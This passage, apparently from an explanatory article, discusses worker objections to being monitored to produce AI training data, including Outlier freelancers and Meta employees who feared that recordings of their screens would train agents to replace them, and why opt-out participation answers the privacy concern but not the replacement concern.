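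Workers object to the loss of privacy and to how little choice they have. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab, disputes that Outlier's freelancers set their own hours and says they work "when the platform wants you to". Someone who depends on that income can't easily refuse monitoring. A salaried employee who objects to her employer's software may risk her job.

Some of Meta's employees also feared that they were training their replacements, and Meta's own plans gave them grounds for this. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. A company may need fewer people to direct and review agents than to do the work themselves. This could happen even if the recordings don't capture everything an employee knows,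 because an agent that handles the routine half of a job lets one person do the work of two.

Meta has suggested optional participation for any revival. That would address the privacy objection better than this one. An employee who opts out keeps most of her own screen out of the data, but if a hundred colleagues with the same job take part, the agent can still learn her work from them.
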